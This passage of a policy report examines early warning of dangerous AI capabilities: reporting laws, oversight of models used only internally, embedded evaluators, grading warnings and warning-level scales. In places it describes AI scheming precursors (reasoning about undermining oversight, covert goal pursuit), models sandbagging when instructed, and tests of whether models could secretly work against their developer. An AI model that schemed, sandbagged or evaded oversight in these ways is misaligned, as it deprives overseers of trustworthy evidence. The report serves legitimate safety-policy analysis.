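Patching takes 84 days in the running example. If a developer reports a capability within 72 hours, patching finishes with five days to spare, but if the report takes 15 days, patching finishes a week too late. An incident report arrives after attackers have the model, whichever deadline applies. New York's 72-hour deadline is an improvement, but it would help far more if it applied to capability reports.

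Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, make the same argument for reporting capabilities. They still value incident reports, which are useful because an accident at one company can warn the others, and because people argue less over whether something happened than over what a test score means. But a system that collects only incidents can't give a warning until someone has been harmed.

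### Why internal models escape

Once a model is on sale, a regulator can learn a good deal about it from customer complaints, outside research and press coverage, even if the developer is uncooperative. The regulator has no such sources for a model that only the developer's staff use.

Kwon and Casper show how this undermines regulators' powers. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls under its authority, then demands information, then checks compliance. But for an internal model, only the company has the facts that would establish that authority, such as the model's capabilities and the computing used to train it. If the regulator doesn't know the model exists, it can't request information about it either.

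The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, which is much more than the state laws provide. But the department would first have to know whom to ask. The bill's ban on deploying a model without complying also applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper note that a company could break the law by running a powerful internal system for years and probably face no consequences unless an employee spoke up or the company released the system.

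New York's register solves part of this problem by identifying the developers, though not their models. The quarterly summaries in California and New York should reveal more, but neither state's law requires developers to submit the underlying test data or gives officials a way to verify the summaries. Under both laws, companies are also expected to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. A developer in California can propose a different reporting schedule if it is reasonable, while in New York the office has to agree to one.

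Internal models also change between reports. A company might assess a model in January, then train it further on its own code and connect it to new tools throughout February. The company decides which changes are large enough to disclose, so it can treat each one as minor. Suppose it reports only changes that improve a model by 10% or more, and each week's change improves the model by 5%. After 13 weeks the model is about 1.9 times as capable (1.05¹³), and no single change has required a report.

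European law reaches further in principle. Under the AI Act, a company can put a system into service "for own use", and Kwon and Casper think most models in serious internal use would fall within the Act's scope. But under the code, detailed model reports are due when a company places a model on the market. For a model used only internally, the AI Office would mainly see a general description of the company's safety processes, and then a report if something went badly wrong.

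In other industries, oversight starts before a product reaches customers. US nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants, and drug companies submit trial plans before testing a medicine on people. For AI, even a short notice that a developer had started using a new model internally would let a regulator ask about it. The notice could include answers to the four questions that Charnock and colleagues would put first. For GPT-4, a notice sent in the first week of internal use would have arrived almost six months before the public release.

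*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, takes a more favourable view of California's approach. It argues that governments risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. California's law is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. The study accepts that the state still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to decide how to sort it. The team knows the subject well, but some members have since moved to organisations with a stake in its conclusions, including Anthropic and the California office that receives the incident reports.

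### Three proposals

Proposals for closing the gap differ in what would prompt a developer to share information. Anthropic has drafted a bill that includes 72-hour alerts. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested a review up to 30 days before a model's release. A former director of CISA has called for a weekly council on AI risks.

Mythos Preview was in internal use for 42 days before its announcement. A 30-day review that ended with the announcement would have begun on day 12. For a model with six months of internal use, the review would begin after about five months, and a model that was never announced would get no review. Such a review gives testers a reasonable amount of time, but it doesn't cover the internal use that comes before it.

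A 72-hour alert could arrive much sooner if the clock starts when a test shows that a model has reached an alert threshold. The warning could then go out during training, long before anyone outside the developer could use the model. If only an incident starts the clock, the alert has the same weakness as New York's law.

A council that met weekly would address the coordination and defence gaps. News would wait three and a half days on average, and seven at most, so urgent cases would also need a telephone call. Regular meetings would let officials and companies get to know one another before an emergency, and members could assign responsibility for dangers that no agency owns. But a council can discuss only what its members bring to it, so it would work best alongside an alert that developers are required to send.

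### The case against mandatory reporting

The best objection is that nobody can define what companies would have to report. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in a critique of a proposed federal framework, argues that loss of control, self-improvement and even cyber and biological capability lack agreed methods of measurement. It points to a 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies. Four years after Congress passed the law, "reportable incident" still had no settled definition, even though cyber incidents are more familiar than dangerous capabilities.

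Vague reporting duties can lead to too many reports as well as too few. O'Brien and colleagues warn that companies afraid of liability might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, as has happened with reports of child abuse material. Others might withhold reports because they are unsure the law would protect them.

One reply is to start with definitions that companies already use. Developers' safety frameworks contain capability thresholds, and OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra had reached one of them. A law could require notice within 72 hours of such a finding, without waiting for scientists to agree on a universal measure. The results would not be comparable between companies, but a maintainer doesn't need to compare them.

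However, this rule would give companies a reason to set their thresholds high, test late or declare results inconclusive to avoid reporting. The law would therefore need a minimum testing schedule, and a duty to report when a company can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold. Someone outside the company would also have to check that it complies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises California's law for having no systematic way to do so, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois will require annual independent audits. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), developers must publish a redacted version of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

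Companies also worry about what governments would do with the information. A central file of dangerous capabilities would attract spies, and a leak could direct attackers to the most useful models. Leaving out training methods and sending each defender only what it needs would reduce the damage from a leak but wouldn't remove the risk. A coordinator with weak security could do more harm than good.

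A government might also use a report against the company that sent it. After the US government forced Anthropic to take down two models in June 2026, a developer could reasonably fear losing a product if it reports candidly. O'Brien and colleagues suggest written agreements that limit what agencies may do with the information, and protection from regulatory liability for the act of reporting. These protections should not stop a government from acting on a grave danger, so they can only partly reassure companies.

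The burden on business is a weaker objection. Kraprayoon and colleagues expect most reports to come from five to ten companies, which already run the tests and can afford to send in the results. Their plan would not restrict what the companies build. Differences between state laws add some work, and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's law as another unique state standard. But the definitions of an incident match, so a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will easily meet California's 15-day one. All three states would also let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead, if one is ever adopted.

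Voluntary reporting is quicker to set up than a legal duty to report, and it can cover things that no legislator thought of. OpenAI's advance notice about Astra shows that companies sometimes give warnings voluntarily. But a company has the strongest reasons to stay quiet when the news is worst for it, for example just before a stock market listing or when a rival is about to release a similar model. A legal duty matters most in those cases, even if it adds little at other times.

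## Checking a developer's warning from outside

When a developer reports a danger, the people who receive the report have to decide how much to trust it. The developer holds most of the evidence and has a great deal of money at stake. It may have reasons both to understate the danger and to exaggerate it.

### Reasons to stay quiet and reasons to exaggerate

A written finding that a model is dangerous could help a plaintiff if the company releases the model anyway and it causes harm. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A warning can also delay a profitable launch or show rivals what has become possible. Officials may not welcome a warning either. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message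 to AI execs* that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders.

A company can also understate a warning it publishes. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3 and expected new capabilities months later than the private figures implied.

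Developers can also benefit from raising an alarm. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the labs, along with a wait of 60 to 90 days before labs use a new model to help develop the next. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called this obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would be shaping regulation to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large labs can absorb such fixed costs, while the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, it would take 0.03% of the $65 billion a year that Anthropic was earning in September, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $40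 million.

Sacks had made a different argument in September, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes at length. He said that if Anthropic and OpenAI found their unreleased models frightening, they could slow down without anyone's permission, because they set the pace. He also doubted that their motives were purely altruistic, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge liability claims and because customers prefer predictable models.

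Both companies were also preparing to sell shares. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June and OpenAI on 8 June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. Investors might take a warning about a model's dangerous capabilities as a sign that the model is valuable. They might equally worry about lawsuits and new laws, so it is hard to know whether the planned listings gave the companies more reason to issue warnings or to withhold them.

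The developers answer that no company can slow the race alone. Experts told Fortune (2026) that a company that tried would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, and that the labs therefore want the government to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. Amodei argues that only a law can ensure everyone complies. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had already said in 2025 that he wanted simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

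Economic models give each side some support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing through the period in which AI takes off. The labs get through it in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research, and restraint by one lab does not slow the race. This favours Amodei's case for a law. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two competitors who would both suffer from a disaster, whichever of them caused it. The size of the disaster then does not affect when each one decides to deploy, and even an earlier, smaller disaster does not stop the race. Making the company that causes a disaster pay for it would restore the incentive to wait, which favours the product liability that Sacks prefers to an approval process.

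Sacks's charge is a good reason to examine the rules a company proposes. It has much less bearing on the company's test results, because a model may be able to break into hospital networks even if its developer would profit from a law against such models.

### Why a rival may not believe a true warning

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, analyzes a model of two competing labs, each with a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that receives a warning may suspect that its rival is exaggerating the risk to gain an advantage.

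The first result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay as it is after conditions have changed. In the model, the labs fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a risk threshold for acting, and even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action.

Competition can stop a lab from acting on a risk it sees, as this invented example shows. Suppose a safety project costs 2 units and would prevent a disaster that would destroy 50. A lab with no rival should start the project once it thinks the chance of disaster is above 2/50, or 4%. If the project would also let a rival overtake, and the lab would lose another 18 units as a result, the threshold rises to 20/50, or 40%. Two labs that both see a 25% chance of disaster will then both carry on without the project. If they started their projects together, neither would fall behind and the threshold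 would return to 4%, but each would first have to trust the other's evidence and its promise to act.

The second result is that a lab can undermine trust in everything it shares by disclosing only its most alarming evidence to make a warning seem more severe. If a lab runs 20 tests and sends its rival the three worst results, the rival cannot tell whether the other 17 were reassuring. The paper finds that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

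Suppose a rival initially sees a 10% chance that a danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. A lab that has found a real danger warns 90% of the time, and one that has found nothing warns 30% of the time to slow its competitor. A warning is then three times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises the odds to 3 to 9 and the probability to 25%. Suppose instead that the rival could soon check for itself, and the fear of getting caught cuts false warnings from 30% to 3%. A warning then raises the odds to 30 to 9, a probability of 77%. If the rival acts only when the probability is at least 40%, it acts on a warning only in the second case.

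Outsiders can assess a lab's silence in the same way. If a lab with a real danger reports it only 40% of the time, and a lab without one never raises a false alarm, then hearing no warning lowers the probability of danger only from 10% to about 6%.

The second result is a problem for early warning because a rival that can nearly verify a capability probably nearly has it, so a warning will convince the rival only at a late stage. A hospital or a software maintainer may never be able to test a frontier model. The developer can address this by sending evidence that is easier to check than to produce. For example, a maintainer who receives a working attack can run it on a spare machine that afternoon, after which the developer's motives hardly matter.

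Rivals can also test each other's models. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published results from running their own safety tests on each other's public models, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reported. OpenAI's GPT-5 was not yet available to test. Testing unreleased models this way would give much earlier warnings, but it would also show each company how advanced the other's models were.

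### Checks that need no permission

Outsiders can check some things without a developer's cooperation, most easily its results on public benchmarks. Epoch AI found that these made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and that no other kind of test is easy to compare across labs and over time. Once a model is on sale, anyone can rerun the public benchmarks within days. Before that, outsiders depend on the developer's own account. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for such accounts, covering what the tests measure, how the developer ran them and how the results affected its decisions.

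Outsiders can see computing capacity much earlier, through chip orders, company accounts and satellite pictures of data centres. Capacity limits what a developer could have trained. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, needs about 29 days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If a company with a tenth of those chips claimed to have finished such a run in a month, outsiders would have good reason to doubt it. But outsiders can't tell from capacity what a model can do, and many leading models of 2026 needed less computing than outsiders assumed.

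Developers sometimes publish results from models that outsiders cannot use. VandeHei and Allen's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model stronger than GPT-6 Astra had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The article adds that experts noted the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. These results are strong evidence of the models' abilities because specialists can check a proof or an attack without access to the model. However, the company chooses which results to publish, so they establish only a minimum for what the model can do.

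Open models eventually let everyone test a capability. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones, without giving a source. By that estimate, if a developer's staff have a model for six weeks before release, an open equivalent arrives about 23 weeks after they first had it. A defender who waits for the open model to confirm a warning has no lead time, because attackers can download it the same day.

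Government institutes can test earlier and more thoroughly than the public, under voluntary agreements with the companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents to produce an attack that worked about half the time. This is good evidence that outside testers find things a developer has missed, but readers know about it because OpenAI chose to publish it.

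| Check | Strength | When outsiders get it |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | Good for comparing models, until scores approach 100% | Days after release |
| Computing capacity and chip purchases | Weak on abilities, useful for exposing impossible claims | Months or years before the models |
| Published results from unreleased models | Strong for the particular ability | Before release, if the company chooses |
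| Open models catching up | Very strong, since anyone can repeat the test | About four months after the best closed models, too late to prepare |
| Tests by government institutes | Strong, if the developer gives good access | Often before release for the government, later or never for the public |

### Evaluators inside the companies

None of these checks reliably covers an unreleased model that a company does not want to discuss. Someone independent has to work inside the company to check such a model reliably. On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators desks, badges and laptops, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" soon afterwards.

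At first, the companies offered less in private than in public. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, cites two people who told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports. Companies have reason to worry about trade secrets, because an evaluator may work for a rival next, but evaluators often need details of how a company trains its models to judge the risk.

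Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had started work as an independent evaluator of the company. Six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and that METR may object publicly without revealing what was removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague. METR's other researchers cannot see the team's work. Most evaluators get far less; SecureBio, for example, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs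 approval to publish.

OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate task, and OpenAI can redact confidential information.

| Evaluator | Scope | Redactions | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices across the company | Narrow categories fixed in advance | No veto, and METR can dispute redactions publicly |
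| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months on whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports, with limits on using conversations with staff |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Confidential information | Its own findings, within the agreed scope |
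| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on the quality of the company's alignment tests | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Results on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | How models work internally during training | Confidential information | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

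Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but its agreement with OpenAI forbids them to publish results about that model. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The ban on publishing matters most for early warning, because if Transluce finds a serious danger in the model, the people who would have to defend against it will learn of it only if OpenAI or the committee tells them. Transluce will at least report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

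OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This is sensible for a flaw in OpenAI's own safeguards, because publishing it would help attackers exploit it. But when a finding concerns what the model can do to other people's software, each week of delay leaves the maintainers of that software a week less to prepare.

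Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators may ask to speak to staff it has not already approved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both views. The terms fall short of what Altman promised, but they are better than the summer's, when the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that those researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgment they considered significantly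 worse than a human's.

Even with limited access, outside reviewers can show that a developer's reassurance is based on weak evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR reported that Anthropic judged how far Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research mainly from a survey of 16 employees, because most of the tests had become too easy for the model.

Sacks disputes that METR is independent, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The Townhall column similarly charges that people who own shares in Anthropic also fund AI safety groups. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. METR has also published findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic, including its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold. Shared donors are a reason to want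 a second evaluator with different funding, especially when METR and Anthropic agree.

### Employees as a source

Employees may know about a danger that their company has not disclosed to any evaluator. In June 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed.

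Altman said that in May 2024 OpenAI removed contract clauses that required staff to stay silent and let the company cancel their stock options (The Decoder, *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*). In July, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements had illegally stopped staff from warning the authorities (EA Crux Project, *Racing Dynamics*).

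Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection covers only staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it excludes an engineer who comes across an alarming result but has no responsibility for safety. It also does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators.

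A dispute at OpenAI centres on conversations with an outside evaluator, METR. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak told the Associated Press that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that he considered talking to METR part of his job.

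Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were justified without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if that person also has legitimate worries about safety. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to speak to evaluators. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. An evaluator who hears no complaints at OpenAI this winter should therefore not be very reassured.

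Employees' warnings also vary in how much of them anyone can check. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that the AI race could threaten humanity by the end of the decade. Resigning gave the warning some weight, but a single test result would be more useful to a defender.

### Grading a warning

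The ICML paper includes a simplified procedure for scoring warnings, based on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) about AI scheming. A monitoring body can begin with four questions that need no mathematics:

1. **Source.** Who made the claim, and did they see the evidence themselves? Write down the exact claim, separating capability from intent and timing.
2. **Access.** What could they examine, for how long, and what did the company remove from their account?
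3. **Motive.** What do they gain if people believe them? Give more weight to a warning that costs the speaker something, such as a delayed launch.
4. **Independent confirmation.** Has anyone else reached the same result from different evidence?

The fourth question needs the most care. In the earlier example, one warning raised a rival's estimate from 10% to 25%. A second warning of the same quality, from a lab with its own tests, would raise it to 50%, but ten news stories quoting the same employee would leave it at 25%. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes an alarm that goes off when several labs cross a pre-declared dangerous-capability threshold within the same period. Such an alarm would be strong confirmation if each lab tested its own model separately.

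| Grade | What it requires | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Independent specialists have repeated the result or checked it directly | Treat it as true |
| B | An outsider with good access supports it, but others cannot see the evidence | Start lasting measures and ask for the evidence |
| C | A source with first-hand knowledge makes a specific claim but has a motive to mislead, and nobody has checked it | Take cheap precautions and arrange a test |
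| D | The claim is second-hand or too vague to test | Look for something testable |

The grade measures how credible a warning is, not how serious the danger is. A mathematical proof from an unreleased model gets an A once mathematicians have checked it, even though the proof is harmless. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed gets a B, because METR had excellent access but Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. The anonymous employees' claim that unreleased models were "far more powerful" would have got a D on its own. The companies' figures on their internal models raise it to a C, and an evaluator free to publish results on one of those models could raise it to a B.

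## Setting warning levels

Someone who believes a warning still has to decide how much to do about it. A scale of warning levels settles this in advance. Each level describes a degree of danger and the actions that named people must take. Volcano observatories have used such scales for decades. AI companies have written scales too, but mainly for their own use.

### The developers' scales

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical model could open entirely new ones. The framework requires safeguards before a High model is released, and also during development for a Critical one. The 2023 version also had Low and Medium levels. Removing them made the scale simpler, but outsiders can no longer see a model move from Low to Medium before it reaches High.

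Google DeepMind sets critical levels for each danger, with alert thresholds below them. Anthropic based its original 2023 scale on biosafety levels, the four grades of precaution that laboratories take with dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level on that scale was a set of safeguards and security measures. The company now relies less on the numbered levels and more on separate thresholds and regular risk reports. It has one threshold for help with known biological weapons, for example, and a higher one for help with novel weapons.

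METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies. The policies share thresholds and measures that the developer itself takes to secure the model's weights and restrict its deployment. A hospital that hears an OpenAI model is rated Critical for cybersecurity knows that OpenAI must do more, but not what the hospital should do. The hospital also cannot compare levels across companies, because each company defines its own. Even one company may use two sets of categories. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, while its Preparedness Framework tracks AI self-improvement instead.

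### Zones, lines and buffers

Pistillo and Stix (2024) propose a common scale that starts much lower in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*. They divide each dangerous capability into precursor capabilities and group these into zones that lead up to a red line. In their main example, where the red line is scheming, an early zone contains a model's ability to reason that others can affect it. Later zones add reasoning about the need to undermine oversight, then pursuing goals covertly, then doing so under strong oversight. Developers would report each precursor capability to a government AI safety institute when they first found it, and the institute would guard the information more closely as models neared the red line.

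Dividing a scale into zones gives outsiders several warnings instead of one, but only if the zones are far enough apart. Sandbagging is in the fourth of the example's six zones, and by December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had found models that could do it when told to. Models had therefore reached the fourth zone within a year of the example's publication.

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework that sets two lines. Crossing the yellow line is an early warning and calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Crossing the red line means suspending development or deployment. The framework considers what the model can do, where the threat comes from and the setting in which people use the model. It therefore comes closer to scoring intent than the American companies'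 scales do. None of the models in the laboratory's first tests crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. About fourteen months later, OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity. Although the two scales differ, capabilities are changing too fast for a yearly review.

Pranav Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* borrows from bank regulation, which makes banks hold more capital against riskier loans. An AI company would owe more testing, isolation and auditing for a riskier model. Mehta's main measure of risk, Effective Compute-at-Risk, is

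ECAR = C × A × R

where C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy and R its reach into other systems, both on a scale from 0 to 1 relative to the highest in the industry. Suppose C is 100 units for a company's newest model. As a research agent in a sandbox, with A = 0.9 and R = 0.05, it scores 100 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5. If staff connect it to the company's production systems and R rises to 0.5, it scores 45. The model has not changed, but it now needs far stronger controls. The developers' own levels would miss this, because they depend mostly on what a model can do.

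Another measure counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model, weighted by their independence and access. Mehta's illustrative access weights run from 1.0 for full access to the model's internals to 0.2 for ordinary use through an interface. If outsiders spend 500 hours with ordinary access, they add only 100 hours to the total. The third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

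Because the scales are relative, a model's score can fall even though the model is as dangerous as before. If a rival builds an agent twice as autonomous, a model's A falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and its score halves. Mehta wants the measures to follow the industry, and adds a separate trigger that tightens controls at once when a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold. That trigger is probably more useful than the score for warning outsiders.

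*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short American policy document from November, calls for an official hazard scale. Standards, energy, defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels and the safeguards for each, and publish them within six months. The scale would be based on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and on the biosafety levels. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents. The document names no author or issuing body, so a reader can't tell who backs it. It also leaves the hardest part, defining the levels, to the agencies.

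### What went wrong and right with older scales

After the attacks of September 2001, the US government introduced a five-colour scale of terrorist threat, from green to red. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour. Officials raised it to orange several times, usually without telling people where the danger was or what to do differently, and airports stayed at orange from 2006 until the scheme ended. Officials had little to gain from lowering the level, since an attack soon afterwards could have ended their careers.

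The replacement, introduced in April 2011, had an "elevated" alert for credible threats and an "imminent" alert for credible, specific and impending ones. Every alert had an expiry date, which solved the problem of a permanent orange level. But the bar was so high that the government issued no alerts for more than four years. In December 2015 it added a bulletin for more general threats. A warning scale needs a lower level that officials can use when their evidence is worrying but incomplete.

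The World Health Organization's 2009 pandemic scale was flawed because its six phases depended on how widely a virus had spread, not on how ill it made people. The organisation declared phase 6 for swine flu on 11 June 2009, although most cases were mild. Some governments had vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6, so they had to buy vaccine for a severe pandemic. In 2013 the organisation replaced the six phases with four and advised countries to base their actions on their own risk assessments. An AI scale that rises only with test scores could have the same flaw, because a high score is weak evidence of whether anyone can or will use the ability to cause harm.

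Volcanologists have a better record. At Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991, scientists used five warning levels, two of which included a time: level 3 meant an eruption was possible within two weeks, and level 4 within 24 hours. They declared level 4 on 7 June. The largest eruption came on 15 June, a week later than the warning implied, but tens of thousands of people had left in time. The scientists also had written rules for lowering the level. After activity decreased, they would wait a week before going from 4 to 3 and 72 hours before going from 3 to 2, in case the activity picked up again.

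A correct warning level can still fail to protect people if nobody has to act on it. In November 2019, New Zealand's scientists raised the alert level at the volcanic island of Whakaari from 1 to 2. Level 2 meant increased unrest but did not close the island, and tour companies kept bringing visitors. The volcano erupted three weeks later, in December, with 47 people on the island, and 22 of them died.

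The US Geological Survey uses separate volcano warning scales for people on the ground and for aircraft, since slow lava can destroy a town without putting any ash in the sky. AI warnings also reach audiences that face different risks. A model that can find software flaws may be an emergency for software maintainers but of no immediate concern to a DNA synthesis company.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

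The reasoning that justified adding a safeguard at a 2% chance of danger is known as the cost-loss rule. If a precaution costs C and prevents a share e of a loss L that would otherwise happen with probability p, it saves p × e × L on average and is worth taking when

p > C / (e × L)

A precaution that costs $50 million and fully prevents a $10 billion loss is worth taking if the chance of that loss is above 0.5% (50 million / 10 billion). If the precaution works half the time, the threshold is 1%.

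Under this rule, more expensive precautions are worth taking only at higher probabilities, so a warning scale needs several levels. The invented example below compares three precautions against the same $10 billion loss.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the loss it prevents | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief the software maintainers and agree on contacts | $1 million | 5% | 0.2% |
| Pay for emergency patching | $50 million | 50% | 1% |
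| Disconnect exposed systems for two weeks | $1 billion | 80% | 12.5% |

Each threshold could mark the start of a warning level. The measures also affect one another. If patching has already halved the expected loss, disconnecting becomes worthwhile only above 25%.

Forecasters can rarely give a precise probability for an AI danger, but they often don't need one. If estimates run from 2% to 10%, every estimate in that range justifies patching but not disconnecting. Experts would have to settle their disagreement only if their estimates fell on both sides of a threshold for action.

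The result depends on whose losses count. If a developer would bear only a tenth of the $10 billion, the first $50 million precaution is worth buying, for the developer, only at a probability above 5%, ten times the threshold for society as a whole. This is a good reason not to let the developer alone decide when a level applies.

The rule fails for extreme losses. If L is the end of humanity and someone gives it a nearly infinite value, even a one-in-a-billion chance justifies almost any expense. A scale can avoid this by requiring some evidence of capability before any expensive measures, however bad the imagined outcome.

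### How false alarms wear down response

A defender who follows the cost-loss rule will have many false alarms. If they issue warnings when the probability is 2%, about 49 out of 50 will not be followed by a disaster, even if every warning was justified. The people warned may see only that nothing happened.

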